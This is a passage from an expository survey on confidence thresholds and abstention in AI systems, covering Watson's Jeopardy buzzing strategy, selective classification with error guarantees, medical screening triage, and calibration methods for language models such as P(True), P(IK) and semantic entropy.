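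The team could have corrected the overconfidence by rescaling the scores and then recalculating the threshold. Keeping the threshold at 50% was cruder and probably came close to the same result, but nobody measured how close.

### After an opponent's mistake

A player who gets a second chance at a clue should usually be more cautious. The simulations gave these thresholds for a $1,000 clue early in the game, again for average human contestants. The middle column assumes that players tend to find the same clues hard, as they did in past games, and the last column assumes that their mistakes are unrelated.

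| Situation | Mistakes tend to coincide | Mistakes are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has answered | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| One opponent was wrong | 0.67–0.68 | 0.49–0.50 |
| Both opponents were wrong | 0.78 | 0.53 |

The small rise in the last column occurs because a player loses less by staying silent when fewer opponents can still answer. Once both opponents have failed, nobody else can score, so N is 0 and the formula gives 0.5, close to the simulated 0.53.

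The much larger rise in the middle column has a different cause. The thresholds apply to the player's confidence on first reading the clue, and an opponent's mistake is evidence that the clue is harder than it looked. In the simulations, a player who started at 80% should have been only 50% confident after both opponents had failed. A threshold of 0.78 on the original confidence therefore corresponds to a roughly even chance of being right when the player has to decide.

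Watson had less reason to raise its threshold on rebounds, because the team's simulator treated its mistakes as unrelated to those of people. Watson also could not hear, so it had no information about its opponents' answers, as Lenchner explains in *Knowing what it knows*. On a clue in the televised match about the decade in which Oreo cookies first appeared, Jennings wrongly said the 1920s. Watson then gave the same answer, as Good Morning America reported. After Jennings's mistake, the probability of that answer was zero, but Watson's confidence in it had not changed. Changing the threshold could not reliably fix this problem, because the confidence score did not take opponents' answers into account.

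### Thresholds near the end of a game

Early in a game, each dollar gained or lost has about the same effect on a player's chance of winning. Near the end, a small change in score can have a very large effect on that chance or none. The main reason is Final Jeopardy, in which a player can at most double their score. A leader with more than twice the second-placed player's score can bet nothing and be certain to win, which the show's followers call a lockout.

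In one practice game, Watson had 28,000 and its opponents had 13,500 and 12,800, with one $800 clue left before Final Jeopardy. Watson had a lockout, meaning that the second-placed player could not catch up even by doubling their score to 27,000. But if that player answered the last clue correctly, they would have 14,300 and could reach 28,600, more than Watson's 28,000.

A right answer from Watson would prevent this and settle the game. A wrong answer would reduce its score to 27,200, still more than twice 13,500, and the second-placed player would again need to answer correctly to stay in contention. A wrong answer would therefore leave Watson no worse off than silence. With L at 0, the threshold L / (G + L) is also 0, so Watson should have buzzed with any answer.

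The threshold can also jump when the lead is at stake. Tesauro and colleagues calculated it for a final $2,000 clue with the opponents at 13,000 and 6,600. When Watson's score is just below 13,000, the threshold is 0.12, because a right answer would put Watson in the lead and a wrong one would probably leave it in second place. Just above 13,000, the threshold is 0.65, because Watson already leads and a mistake would drop it to second. By the cost rule, a threshold of 0.12 means that a mistake does about one-seventh as much harm as a right answer does good, while 0.65 means that it does almost twice as much harm as a right answer does good.

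With the same opponents and the same clue, the best policy changes several more times as Watson's score approaches and passes 26,000, twice the score of its nearest rival.

| Watson's score | If right | If wrong | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 | 25,000 | 21,000 | Never buzz, because a lockout is out of reach |
| 25,000 | 27,000 | 23,000 | Buzz at any confidence, because a right answer secures a lockout |
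| 27,000 | 29,000 | 25,000 | Accept some risk to stop the rival from breaking the lockout |
| 29,000 | 31,000 | 27,000 | Buzz at any confidence, because a mistake alone can't break the lockout |

At a still higher score, Watson should again stay silent. Suppose it has 31,000. If it stays silent, the rival can reach at most 15,000 and then double to 30,000, so Watson is certain to win. If it buzzes and is wrong, it falls to 29,000, and the rival could still overtake it. Watson had a special rule for such positions, which applied in the second round after players had found all the Daily Doubles (hidden clues that only the player who picks them may answer). The rule prohibited buzzing at any confidence if silence guaranteed a lockout and a wrong answer would remove that guarantee. A right answer can't improve on certain victory, so G is 0 and the threshold is L / L, or 1.

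People can easily get these positions wrong under pressure. In another practice game, Watson answered the final $2,000 clue wrongly and fell to $23,200, while a former champion had $12,800. If the champion had stayed silent, he or she could still have won by doubling to $25,600 in Final Jeopardy. The champion buzzed on the rebound, answered wrongly and dropped to $10,800, which made Watson's lead unbeatable. Even a right answer would not have improved the champion's prospects.

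To calculate thresholds for such positions, Watson simulated the remaining clues and Final Jeopardy many times for each possible result of the current clue. It used statistics from about 3,000 past episodes to imitate the human players. At each level of confidence, it then compared its chance of winning if it buzzed with its chance if it stayed silent. An exact calculation was too slow for live play when two or more clues remained after the current one, so the team used an approximation that took one or two seconds, and only when no more than five clues remained. Earlier in the game, Watson normally used the fixed 50% threshold.

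Tesauro and colleagues guessed, without measuring it directly, that the endgame calculations raised Watson's chance of winning by only 0.5 to 1 percentage point. In simulations, all of Watson's strategies together, including those for betting and choosing clues, raised its win rate from 50% to 70%.

### The televised match and an error at 97%

Before the broadcast, Watson played two series of practice games against former contestants. It won 47 of 73 games (64%) against ordinary contestants and then, after improvements, 39 of 55 (71%) against players who had reached the late rounds of the show's championship tournament. The televised match lasted only two games. *Computer creams human 'Jeopardy!' champs* (Oberman, 2011) gives the final totals as $77,147 for Watson, $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter. Watson had secured the match before the last five clues of the second game, so buzzing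 or staying silent made no difference in its endgame calculation.

The practice games are better evidence of Watson's strength than the match, but neither shows how much of its success came from good confidence scores, because Watson was also very fast on the buzzer. The team estimated that it would win the buzz about 70% of the time against two top champions who were also trying to buzz. Wrong answers lose money, and in *Smartest Machine*, a set of answers to viewers' questions, Ferrucci (2011) points out that this speed helps only a player who can tell whether they have the right answer.

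Daily Doubles provide clearer evidence. The player must answer these clues and choose a stake, so confidence determines how much to risk. In simulations, Watson won 64% of games when it used the same confidence for every Daily Double, and 67% when it estimated its confidence from its performance on earlier clues in the category. Players met only one or two of these clues per game, so a gain of three percentage points is considerable.

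Watson's most famous mistake came in Final Jeopardy, where it also had to answer. In the category "U.S. Cities", it answered Toronto with 14% confidence, while the correct answer, Chicago, had 11%. Ferrucci notes that Watson would have stayed silent on an ordinary clue. Watson had staked less than $1,000, and Ferrucci says this was because it had low confidence in the category and bet little to protect its lead. Discover's *Jeopardy, Day 2* carried a report that attributed the small stake to low confidence in this answer, but players choose their stakes before they see the clue.

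Watson made a less famous mistake that was more serious for a program that relied on a threshold. The clue called for a word from the Latin for "end" that also means a place where trains can originate. The answer was "terminus", but Watson answered "finis", a Latin word for "end", with a displayed confidence of 97%. Its next choices were "Constantinople" at 13% and "Pig Latin" at 10%. "Finis" fits the first half of the clue but has nothing to do with trains. In a weighted sum, strong evidence for one part of a clue can outweigh missing evidence for another, which may be what happened here. Any threshold high enough to block this answer would also have blocked every right answer scored at 97% or below.

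About 3 in 100 answers given at 97% confidence should be wrong, so one such error does not show that the scores were badly calibrated. In the blog post *Constantinople isn't just a Train in Rome* (2011), a viewer counted 30 of 120 clues on which Watson's top answer was wrong, including eight on which its confidence was high. On another nine, its top answer was right but its confidence was low. To judge Watson's calibration at high confidence, we would also need to know how many of its highly confident answers were right.

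## Image classifiers that abstain to guarantee an error rate

Watson's engineers fixed its buzzer threshold at 50% and then measured how often its answers were right. An operator can instead choose an acceptable error rate and search for a threshold that achieves it. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, gave a method for doing this with neural networks that classify images. They preferred an error rate to Chow's costs because those costs can be hard to specify. Few people could say how many needless handovers from an autopilot to a driver would be as bad as one mistake by the autopilot.

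The method uses a trained network and doesn't change it. The score for each image is the network's highest class probability, and if it is below a threshold, the output is "don't know". The operator chooses a target error rate r for the images the network classifies, and a small number δ that limits the chance that the method picks a threshold that misses the target.

### Searching for the threshold

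The method needs m held-out images with known labels.

1. It runs the network on the held-out images and sorts them by score.
2. It tries a threshold that accepts the higher-scoring half and counts the mistakes among the accepted images.
3. From this count, it calculates an upper bound b on the error rate the threshold would have on new images.
4. If b is below r, it tries a lower threshold, which accepts more images. Otherwise it tries a higher one.
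5. It repeats this k times, halving the range of possible thresholds each time, where k is log₂ m rounded up. It then outputs the last threshold and its bound.

If the network makes e mistakes on n accepted images, b is the solution of

Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ/k, summed over j from 0 to e.

The left side is the probability of making e or fewer mistakes on n images if the true error rate is b. The bound is therefore the error rate at which a result this good would have a probability of only δ/k. The method divides δ by k because it tries k thresholds, and each one adds a chance that a lucky result makes the bound too low.

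Geifman and El-Yaniv proved that

Pr(selective risk > b) < δ,

where the probability is over the random choice of held-out images. With δ at 0.001, fewer than one held-out set in a thousand would lead to a threshold with a true error rate above its bound. The proof assumes nothing about the network or the score, but the held-out images and the new ones must be independent samples from the same source.

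### An example with 400 images

Suppose an operator has 400 held-out images and wants an error rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence. Then k is 9 and δ/k is about 0.0056. A hypothetical network might give these results in the first three steps.

| Images accepted | Mistakes | Observed error rate | Bound b | Next threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.5% | 3.6% | lower |
| 300 | 9 | 3.0% | 6.5% | higher |
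| 250 | 3 | 1.2% | 4.3% | lower |

With 300 images accepted, the classifier makes nine mistakes. This observed error rate of 3% is below the 5% target, but it is not strong enough evidence that the true rate is below 5%. The remaining six steps search between 250 and 300 accepted images.

If the network makes no mistakes, the equation simplifies to b = 1 − (δ/k)^(1/n). A perfect record on 100 accepted images gives a bound of 5.1%, which misses the target. To meet it, the network would need at least 102 right answers in a row. For a 2% error rate with 99.9% confidence, it would need 451, which is more images than the operator has.

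### The results on ImageNet

Geifman and El-Yaniv had far more data. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they used about 25,000 images to find the threshold and about 25,000 others to test it. Their best-known result uses the "top-5" standard, under which an answer is right if the correct category is among the network's five most probable. With a target error of 2% and 99.9% confidence, the ResNet-50 network answered 59.4% of the test images with an error rate of 1.9%. VGG-16, an older network, answered 53.5% at the same target.

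Coverage was much lower when only the network's first choice counted. ResNet-50 then answered 25.9% of the images at a 2% error target, 48.8% at 5% and 65.0% at 10%.

In all 38 settings that Geifman and El-Yaniv reported, across three image datasets, the test error was below the target. This shows that the bound wasn't too optimistic in practice, but 38 tests are too few to check a failure rate of one in a thousand, which only the proof supports.

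### Why ranking is enough for the guarantee

The search uses the scores only to rank the images, so squaring every score would change the threshold's value but not which images the network accepts. A score that ranks images badly lowers coverage or leaves the search with a bound well above the target, but it doesn't make the guarantee false.

The choice of score made a large difference on ImageNet. Geifman and El-Yaniv also tried running each image through the network many times with random parts switched off, and treating variation in the output as doubt. At 60% coverage, the network's first choice was wrong more than 20% of the time with this score, compared with 10% when the score was the network's top probability.

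An operator who skips the search and reads the score as a probability also needs calibrated scores. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* reported that modern networks tend to be overconfident, so a threshold of 0.95 could let through more than 5% errors. The problem affected several types of network, in both image and document classification. Temperature scaling corrected the scores on every dataset except one, a collection of Reuters news stories, and it did better than more flexible methods on images.

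Calibration also matters to someone deciding about a single image, because the guarantee covers only the average over all accepted images. In the example with 400 images, the network made one mistake on the 200 highest-scoring images but six on the 50 ranked between 250th and 300th, so an image just above the threshold can be much more likely to be misclassified than the guaranteed rate suggests.

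### How far real rankings fall short

If a network with overall accuracy a ranked all its correct answers above its wrong ones, as the Watson team's imaginary system does, it could answer a share a of the images without any mistakes. If it answered a larger share c, its accuracy on those images would be a/c. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far real classifiers fall below this standard.

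Geifman and El-Yaniv's figures imply that ResNet-50's first choice was right on at least 72% of the ImageNet test images. If its confidence scores had ranked every right answer above every wrong one, it could have answered all of those images with no errors. With its actual scores, it answered only 26% of the test images with a 2% error target.

Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to five causes. Some images are ambiguous, the network may be too weak for the task, its score may rank answers badly, and a small held-out set makes the measurements noisy. The fifth cause combines imperfect training with changes in the data. The standard is somewhat unfair because no score can predict which label an ambiguous image will have.

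Recalibration does little to close the gap. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error but left the gap almost unchanged. In one of Rabanser and Papernot's examples, a temperature of 3 reverses the order of two images by changing their top probabilities from 0.58 and 0.51 to 0.41 and 0.43. However, this requires an unusual combination of logits. Another common method, histogram binning, sorts scores into a few groups and gives everything in a group the same score. This can improve calibration, but it makes ranking worse because it discards the order within each group.

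Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap the most, since this adds information about each image that can change how the images are ranked. Rabanser and Papernot also describe checking the ranking by training a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. If it predicts them better than the first model's own confidence does, the ranking can still improve. Most of their experiments used small image collections, so the size of each effect may differ in large modern systems.

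### New images that differ from the held-out ones

The guarantee no longer holds if the data change after the operator sets the threshold. Rabanser and Papernot added noise, blur and weather effects to test images, and also tested a cancer detector on tissue images from a hospital that had supplied none of its training data. As the changes became more severe, accuracy fell further below that of a perfect ranking. The network gave wrong answers with high confidence, and abstaining no longer left it with the easy images.

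*Available Guardrails* (2026) tested a program that sorts written requests by what the user wants. When the share of requests that fit none of its categories rose to 30%, the program's precision under its old threshold fell to 0.753. Adjusting for the exact new mixture restored precision to 0.935, but coverage fell to 0.455.

A change in the right answers is harder to correct for when the requests look the same, as might happen if a company moved refunds to another department. After a 5% change of this kind, resetting the threshold with new labels brought precision back to 0.913 but roughly halved coverage. After a 10% change, the program abstained on everything. Such changes are also hard to notice. With 2,000 checks, monitoring detected a 2.5% change only 11.3% of the time.

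*Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that a guarantee against arbitrary changes must either make assumptions about their structure or let the program sometimes abstain. A threshold on the top probability is a poor way to decide when to abstain, because a network can be very confident about something it has never seen. Ruggieri and Pugnana therefore distinguish between rejecting ambiguous cases, which lie near the boundary between two classes, and rejecting novel ones, which lie far from the training data. They cite a medical program that uses a separate novelty test to abstain on patients younger than those it was trained on.

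### Unequal effects on different groups

A classifier can meet a guaranteed average error rate and still have a much higher error rate in a small group. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), by Jones and colleagues, found that abstaining can widen the accuracy gap between groups while improving average accuracy.

This can happen when a network relies on a misleading cue. Suppose nearly all the ducks in its training photographs are on water. The network may then misclassify ducks on grass with high confidence, and a higher threshold will mainly remove lower-confidence answers. The table shows invented results for 1,000 photographs.

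| Group | Errors without abstention | Errors with abstention |
|---|---|---|
| 900 birds in their usual setting | 90 of 900 (10%) | 10 of 750 (1.3%) |
| 100 birds in an unusual setting | 40 of 100 (40%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| All birds | 130 of 1,000 (13%) | 35 of 800 (4.4%) |

The average error rate falls by two-thirds, but the rate in the smaller group rises from 40% to 50%. An operator who looked only at the last row would think abstention was working well.

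Jones and colleagues found that abstention can still work well if the network is equally accurate on all groups before it starts abstaining. The survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) describes their remedy, a training method that aims for good performance on every group rather than only on average. An operator could also search for a separate threshold for each group, but each group would need its own held-out images. With about 100 images, the search takes 7 steps instead of the earlier 9, so the network would need 97 right answers in a row, not 102, to meet a 5% error target at 95% confidence. A group with fewer than 97 images could never meet the target.

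Equal error rates would not ensure that everyone is equally likely to get an answer. Rabanser and Papernot warn that an institution could use uncertainty as an excuse to turn away people it would rather not serve. The harm from abstention depends partly on what happens to the people the program declines to judge.

### Mammograms that go to a doctor

In breast cancer screening, a program can pass uncertain scans to radiologists, who would have read them anyway. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a Dutch test of this arrangement by Sarah Verboom and colleagues. They used 41,469 past screening exams from 15,522 women in Utrecht, where two radiologists normally read each exam. They set the thresholds on half the data and tested them on the other half.

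For each exam, the program computes the probability of cancer and how uncertain that probability is. If the uncertainty is low, the program decides alone whether to recall the woman for further tests. Otherwise, two radiologists read the exam as usual. Verboom explained that the probability alone would not be enough because deep networks tend to be overconfident.

The program gave a confident result for 38% of exams. The combined system detected 6.6 cancers per 1,000 exams, compared with 6.7 for the radiologists, and recalled 23.6 women per 1,000, compared with 23.9. The AUROC for cancer was 0.96 on exams with a confident result and 0.87 on the rest. The program confidently classified as normal only one cancer that screening had found, and one of the two radiologists had also judged that scan normal. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result, but two radiologists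 then read their exams as usual.

Verboom and colleagues chose thresholds that matched the radiologists' performance and did not give a formal bound on the error rate. A bound on overall errors would mean little here. Fewer than 1% of the exams came from women with a detected cancer, so a program that called every exam normal would satisfy a 1% limit. A useful guarantee would have to limit missed cancers and false alarms separately, and Geifman and El-Yaniv left that problem for later work.

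A program can help in this way even if it is worse than a radiologist overall. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) reports a German study of a program tested on exams from two screening sites that had supplied no training data. Alone, the program found 84.6% of the cancers and correctly cleared 91.3% of the healthy women, while a single radiologist found 87.2% and cleared 93.4%. When the program decided only the exams it was confident about and referred the rest to the radiologist, the two together found 2.6 percentage points more of the cancers than the radiologist alone and correctly cleared 1.0 point more of the healthy women. Vara, the company that makes the program, funded the study.

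Both studies simulated decisions on old exams. A Spanish trial has since tested a related arrangement on 31,301 women during screening. The program alone cleared low-risk exams, and two radiologists read the others with its help. This reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6%, according to the trial's abstract on cancer.fr. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that cancer detection rose by 15% and recalls by nearly as much. The extra detections probably came from the program's help on the exams that radiologists still read, since clearing low-risk exams can only miss cancers.

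### Conformal abstention for language models

Language models can also abstain with a guarantee. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) used conformal prediction, a family of methods that give guarantees for almost any model by using held-out examples. They tested it on Gemini Pro, a Google model from 2023. The model answered each question once, then ten more times with some randomness. It then counted how many of the extra answers agreed with the original, and this count was the score.

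To set the threshold, the method uses n questions with known answers. It takes the lowest threshold that satisfies

(W + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where W is the number of wrong answers the model gives at that threshold and α is the target. The added 1s treat the next question as if the model were going to answer it wrongly. With 299 questions and a target of 10%, the model may give up to 29 wrong answers.

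This guarantees that the chance of a wrong answer to a new question is at most α, averaged over the sets of held-out questions the operator might have drawn. An unlucky set can still produce a threshold with an error rate above α. Geifman and El-Yaniv's δ limits the chance of this, and Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also tested versions with such a limit.

The two methods also count errors differently. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method limits the share of wrong answers among the questions the model answers, while conformal abstention limits their share among all questions, including unanswered ones. Suppose a model answers 20 questions out of 100 and gets 8 wrong. Its error rate is 8% of all questions, which meets a 10% target, but 40% of its answers are wrong. A model that never answers would meet any target for this overall rate. A user deciding whether to trust an answer needs the rate among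 answered questions, but an operator who has to correct every mistake may care more about the total.

The share of wrong answers among all questions is easier to control than selective risk, because raising the threshold can increase selective risk but never that share. In the ten-answer example near the start, raising the threshold from 0.76 to 0.82 removes two right answers and no wrong ones, so selective risk increases from 1 in 6 to 1 in 4, while the share of wrong answers among all ten questions stays at 1 in 10. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that Geifman and El-Yaniv's search relies on higher thresholds being safer, so it can miss a threshold that would have met the target. The bound it reports is still valid.

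One test used 3,200 held-out questions about when a person could have visited a place, with a target error rate of 10%. The method based on agreement gave wrong answers to 8.2% of all questions and abstained on 11.7%. Using the probability of the answer's text as the score gave a similar error rate, 8.4%, but almost twice as many abstentions, 21.9%. As a share of answered questions, the errors were about 9.3% and 10.8%, so the second method met its target, which counts all questions, even though more than 10% of its answers were wrong. On trivia questions with short answers, the two scores did about equally well.

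These error rates also depend on the language model that judged whether each answer matched the correct one. The researchers checked 100 of its judgments by hand and found 4 mistakes. They estimated that the true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points higher than measured. Comparing answers for agreement can't reveal a mistake that the answering model makes every time.

*SIFT* (2026) applies Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure to a detector that checks the written reasoning of language models and abstains when its verdict is unreliable. The guarantee limits the share of wrong verdicts among those the detector gives, but it is weaker than the original because it holds only as the number of checked examples grows without limit. It also requires that at least one of the thresholds chosen in advance meets the target error rate.

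## Language models asked whether their own answers are true

Conformal abstention needed ten extra answers from Gemini Pro to score one answer. A method that takes less computation is to show a model its own answer and ask whether it is true. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested this at Anthropic in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. They used four models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training. Except in one brief experiment, the models had been trained only to predict text, with no further training as assistants.

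The researchers first checked token probabilities on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt listed lettered options and the model only had to give a letter, the largest models were well calibrated across a wide range of tests. Calibration was worse when a model had to write out the chosen option in full. It was also worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options, because even the largest model chose that answer too rarely.

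### P(True) and judging a proposed answer

Most questions don't come with lettered options, so Kadavath and colleagues turned the check itself into a question with two options.

1. The model answers a question, such as who was the first president of the United States.
2. A new prompt repeats the question, gives the proposed answer, and asks whether it is (A) true or (B) false.
3. The score, P(True), is the probability that the model assigns to option A.

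Asking a model whether its answer is true takes only one more short step after the answer. If the model's operator hides token probabilities, one can instead repeat the question many times and count how often the model replies "True". *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) uses both token probabilities and repeated sampling.

With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. With 20 examples it became reasonably well calibrated. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models, whose mistakes were presumably more obvious. Showing a model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, though more for short answers than for code or worked math solutions.

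Kadavath and colleagues measured how often answers scoring above a threshold of 0.5 were right, though they did not build a program that withheld the rest. Answers above the threshold were much more likely to be right than answers in general, and the difference grew with the size of the model. But the same network gives the answer and judges it, so if it has learned something false, both steps can go wrong together.

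### P(IK) and predicting success in advance

A program could save more work by estimating, before it answers, how likely it is to be right. Kadavath and colleagues called this second score P(IK), for "I know". It depends only on the question, and the model needs extra training to produce it.

For each trivia question, the model wrote 30 answers. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". The best prediction for that question is therefore 20/30, or 0.67. The researchers added a separate output to the network for this number and trained the whole network to predict it.

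On new trivia questions, P(IK) was well calibrated. The table gives the largest model's AUROC on these and on other tasks. The last column shows the results when training also covered arithmetic, programming and LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the missing last word of a passage.

| Test | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
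| Programming | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Math word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| LAMBADA | 0.61 | 0.85 |

Training on trivia alone transferred worst to LAMBADA, where the model gave nearly every passage a low P(IK). On arithmetic, P(IK) still ranked questions well but was poorly calibrated. The mean squared error of the predictions was 0.194 after training on trivia and 0.042 after training on all four tasks. The scores on unfamiliar tasks were mostly too low, so a threshold chosen on trivia would have made the program decline many questions it could answer. Training on all four tasks helped even with math word problems, which were in neither training set.

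A model's P(IK), its estimate of the probability that it knows the answer to a question, partly reflects what that particular model knows, not just how hard the question is for any model. Researchers tested this by comparing two models of equal size trained on different collections of text. When only one model answered a question correctly, that model's P(IK) was slightly higher on average. On questions that only the first model answered correctly, its average was 0.46 and the second model's was 0.41. On questions that only the second answered correctly, its average was 0.48 and the first model's was 0.41.

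The score changed with information in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when the prompt included an encyclopedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, although the training had never included such articles.

### Why token probability depends on wording

The cheapest score is the probability of the answer's own text, which the model computes anyway. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so long answers score lower than short ones. Two tokens at 0.9 each give 0.81, but ten give 0.35. A common correction, which *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses, is the geometric mean,

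(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m),

where m is the number of tokens. Both answers then score 0.9.

The correction can also hide a low probability on the one token that matters. Suppose the last token of a ten-token sentence is a year. If the model gives the year a probability of 0.3 and each of the other nine tokens 0.99, the geometric mean is 0.88.

A more basic problem, mentioned earlier, is that a model may divide its probability among several wordings of one answer. Asked for the capital of France, a model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.40, "It's Paris" 0.30, "France's capital is Paris" 0.25 and "Lyon" 0.05. The most probable wording scores only 0.40, although the model gives Paris 0.95 in total. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, point out that one can sometimes add up the probabilities of the wordings, as in this case, but that a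 complicated claim has too many wordings to list. Lettered options avoid the problem because each answer has only one wording.

Questions with several right answers cause a similar problem. A model asked to name any prime number below 208 may divide its probability among dozens of correct numbers. Lin and colleagues found that GPT-3's token probabilities were far too low on such questions.

### Semantic entropy

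One remedy is to sample several answers and compare their meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed a score for this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*.

1. The model answers the question once with very little randomness. This is the answer to be scored.
2. It answers the same question ten more times with more randomness.
3. A language model sorts these ten answers into groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, as "Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" do.
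4. The program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescales the totals to sum to 1. If it has no access to token probabilities, it uses each group's share of the answers.
5. It computes the entropy of the groups, −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability or share of each group. A higher value means more disagreement.

Farquhar and colleagues give the example of sotorasib, a cancer drug. Asked for its target, a model sometimes names the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. Suppose that three of five sampled answers say G12C and two say G12D, all in different words. The shares are 0.6 and 0.4, so the semantic entropy is

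−(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) = 0.31 + 0.37 = 0.67.

This is close to ln 2, or 0.69, the maximum for two groups. Treating the five wordings as five different answers would give ln 5, or 1.61, even if all five had named the same variant.

A simpler score is the share of answers in the largest group. The next table compares the two for five answers.

| Sizes of the groups | Largest share | Semantic entropy |
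|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4 and 1 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 3 and 2 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 3, 1 and 1 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 | 0.2 | 1.61 |

Unlike the share of the most common answer, entropy depends on how the minority answers are divided. But it isn't the probability that an answer is right, so an operator has to tune the threshold.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models from 2023 on five sets of questions that needed full-sentence answers. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79. P(True) and the entropy of the token probabilities, which treats each wording as a separate answer, both scored about 0.70. A classifier that read the model's internal activity, a simpler relative of P(IK), scored 0.69 and did worse on types of question it had not been trained on. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so it may trail by less in today's much larger models.

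The grouping step also makes mistakes. One model, asked when a British television service launched, answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The program put the two versions in separate groups and wrongly treated the model as uncertain.

Like conformal abstention, semantic entropy misses any error that a model makes every time. A model that learned a common misconception from its training text may repeat it in all ten answers, which gives an entropy of 0. Resampling reveals only errors that change from one attempt to the next, which Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations.

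Older results for GPT-4 fit this explanation. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) took ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed as a confidence score. The score's calibration error was 0.08 on trivia but 0.45 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

### What later training did to calibration

Mattei and Loureiro report that calibration tends to get worse when developers train a model further to give the answers people want. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes an early measurement of this effect. Two plots compare the probabilities GPT-4 gave to options A to D on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with how often those options were right. The probabilities generally matched the frequencies before the later training, but calibration was significantly worse afterward. The report doesn't give a number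 for the error.

Tian and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback worsens calibration because it concentrates probability on the answers people prefer instead of matching probability to how often each answer is right. In their test of the open model Llama 2, this training generally made its token probabilities less well calibrated.

Lost calibration may be easy to restore if the training has exaggerated all the probabilities in the same way. Kadavath and colleagues used a single temperature of 2.5 to largely restore an assistant's calibration on three tests after it had been trained on human feedback. They warned that more intensive training might cause distortions that adjusting the temperature could not correct.

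More recent work suggests that a model's calibration depends on how it was trained. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model: one trained only to predict text, one also trained to imitate example answers, and one then trained further on people's preferences between answers. The first two were better calibrated over the meanings of their answers, while the third was significantly miscalibrated. Training to predict text and to imitate examples rewarded the model for assigning accurate probabilities, but the preference training did not.

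The paper's theory may also explain why written reasoning disrupts calibration. Under the theory, a model is calibrated over meanings only if it can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing. That is hard when the answer depends on long reasoning it has not yet written.

### Confidence stated in words

Many commercial models don't provide token probabilities. Verbal confidence needs no special access, since the user just asks the model how sure it is. Lin and colleagues were the first to train a model to give calibrated ratings of this kind. They labelled each of GPT-3's answers to about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems with its accuracy on that type of problem. They then trained GPT-3 on these labels and had it rate its answers to new types of problem.

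On questions with several right answers, the trained model's ratings of its own answers had a mean squared error of 0.22, compared with 0.37 for token probability. On multiplication and division, token probability did better, with an error of 0.10 compared with 0.16 for the ratings. Giving every answer the same rating would have done as well as the model did there, so the training had not produced a generally reliable score.

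Tian and colleagues found that larger models could give useful ratings without such training. On trivia, GPT-4's calibration error was 0.02 when it stated its confidence as a percentage and 0.08 when agreement among ten answers was used as the measure of confidence. On TruthfulQA, the error for stated percentages was 0.35. Asking for four possible answers with a probability for each reduced this to 0.20, perhaps because the model had to consider alternatives. Asking it to reason step by step first did not improve calibration.

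The stated percentages were better calibrated but did not consistently rank answers better. Tian and colleagues measured ranking by the area under a curve of accuracy against coverage, where 1 is ideal. On trivia, GPT-4 scored 0.94 with stated percentages and 0.95 with agreement, while the early model Claude 1 scored 0.84 and 0.92. A stated percentage takes one request, whereas measuring agreement takes ten, and for GPT-4 the loss in ranking was small.

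### The effect of the rating scale

Recent models still tend to repeat a few percentages when they rate their confidence. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for confidence ratings on general knowledge, arithmetic and common misconceptions. The three most common ratings made up at least 78% of each model's responses. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often, and 85% of those answers were right. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 to 68% of its answers, but only 79% of those were right. Even the strictest possible threshold would not filter out the errors among them.

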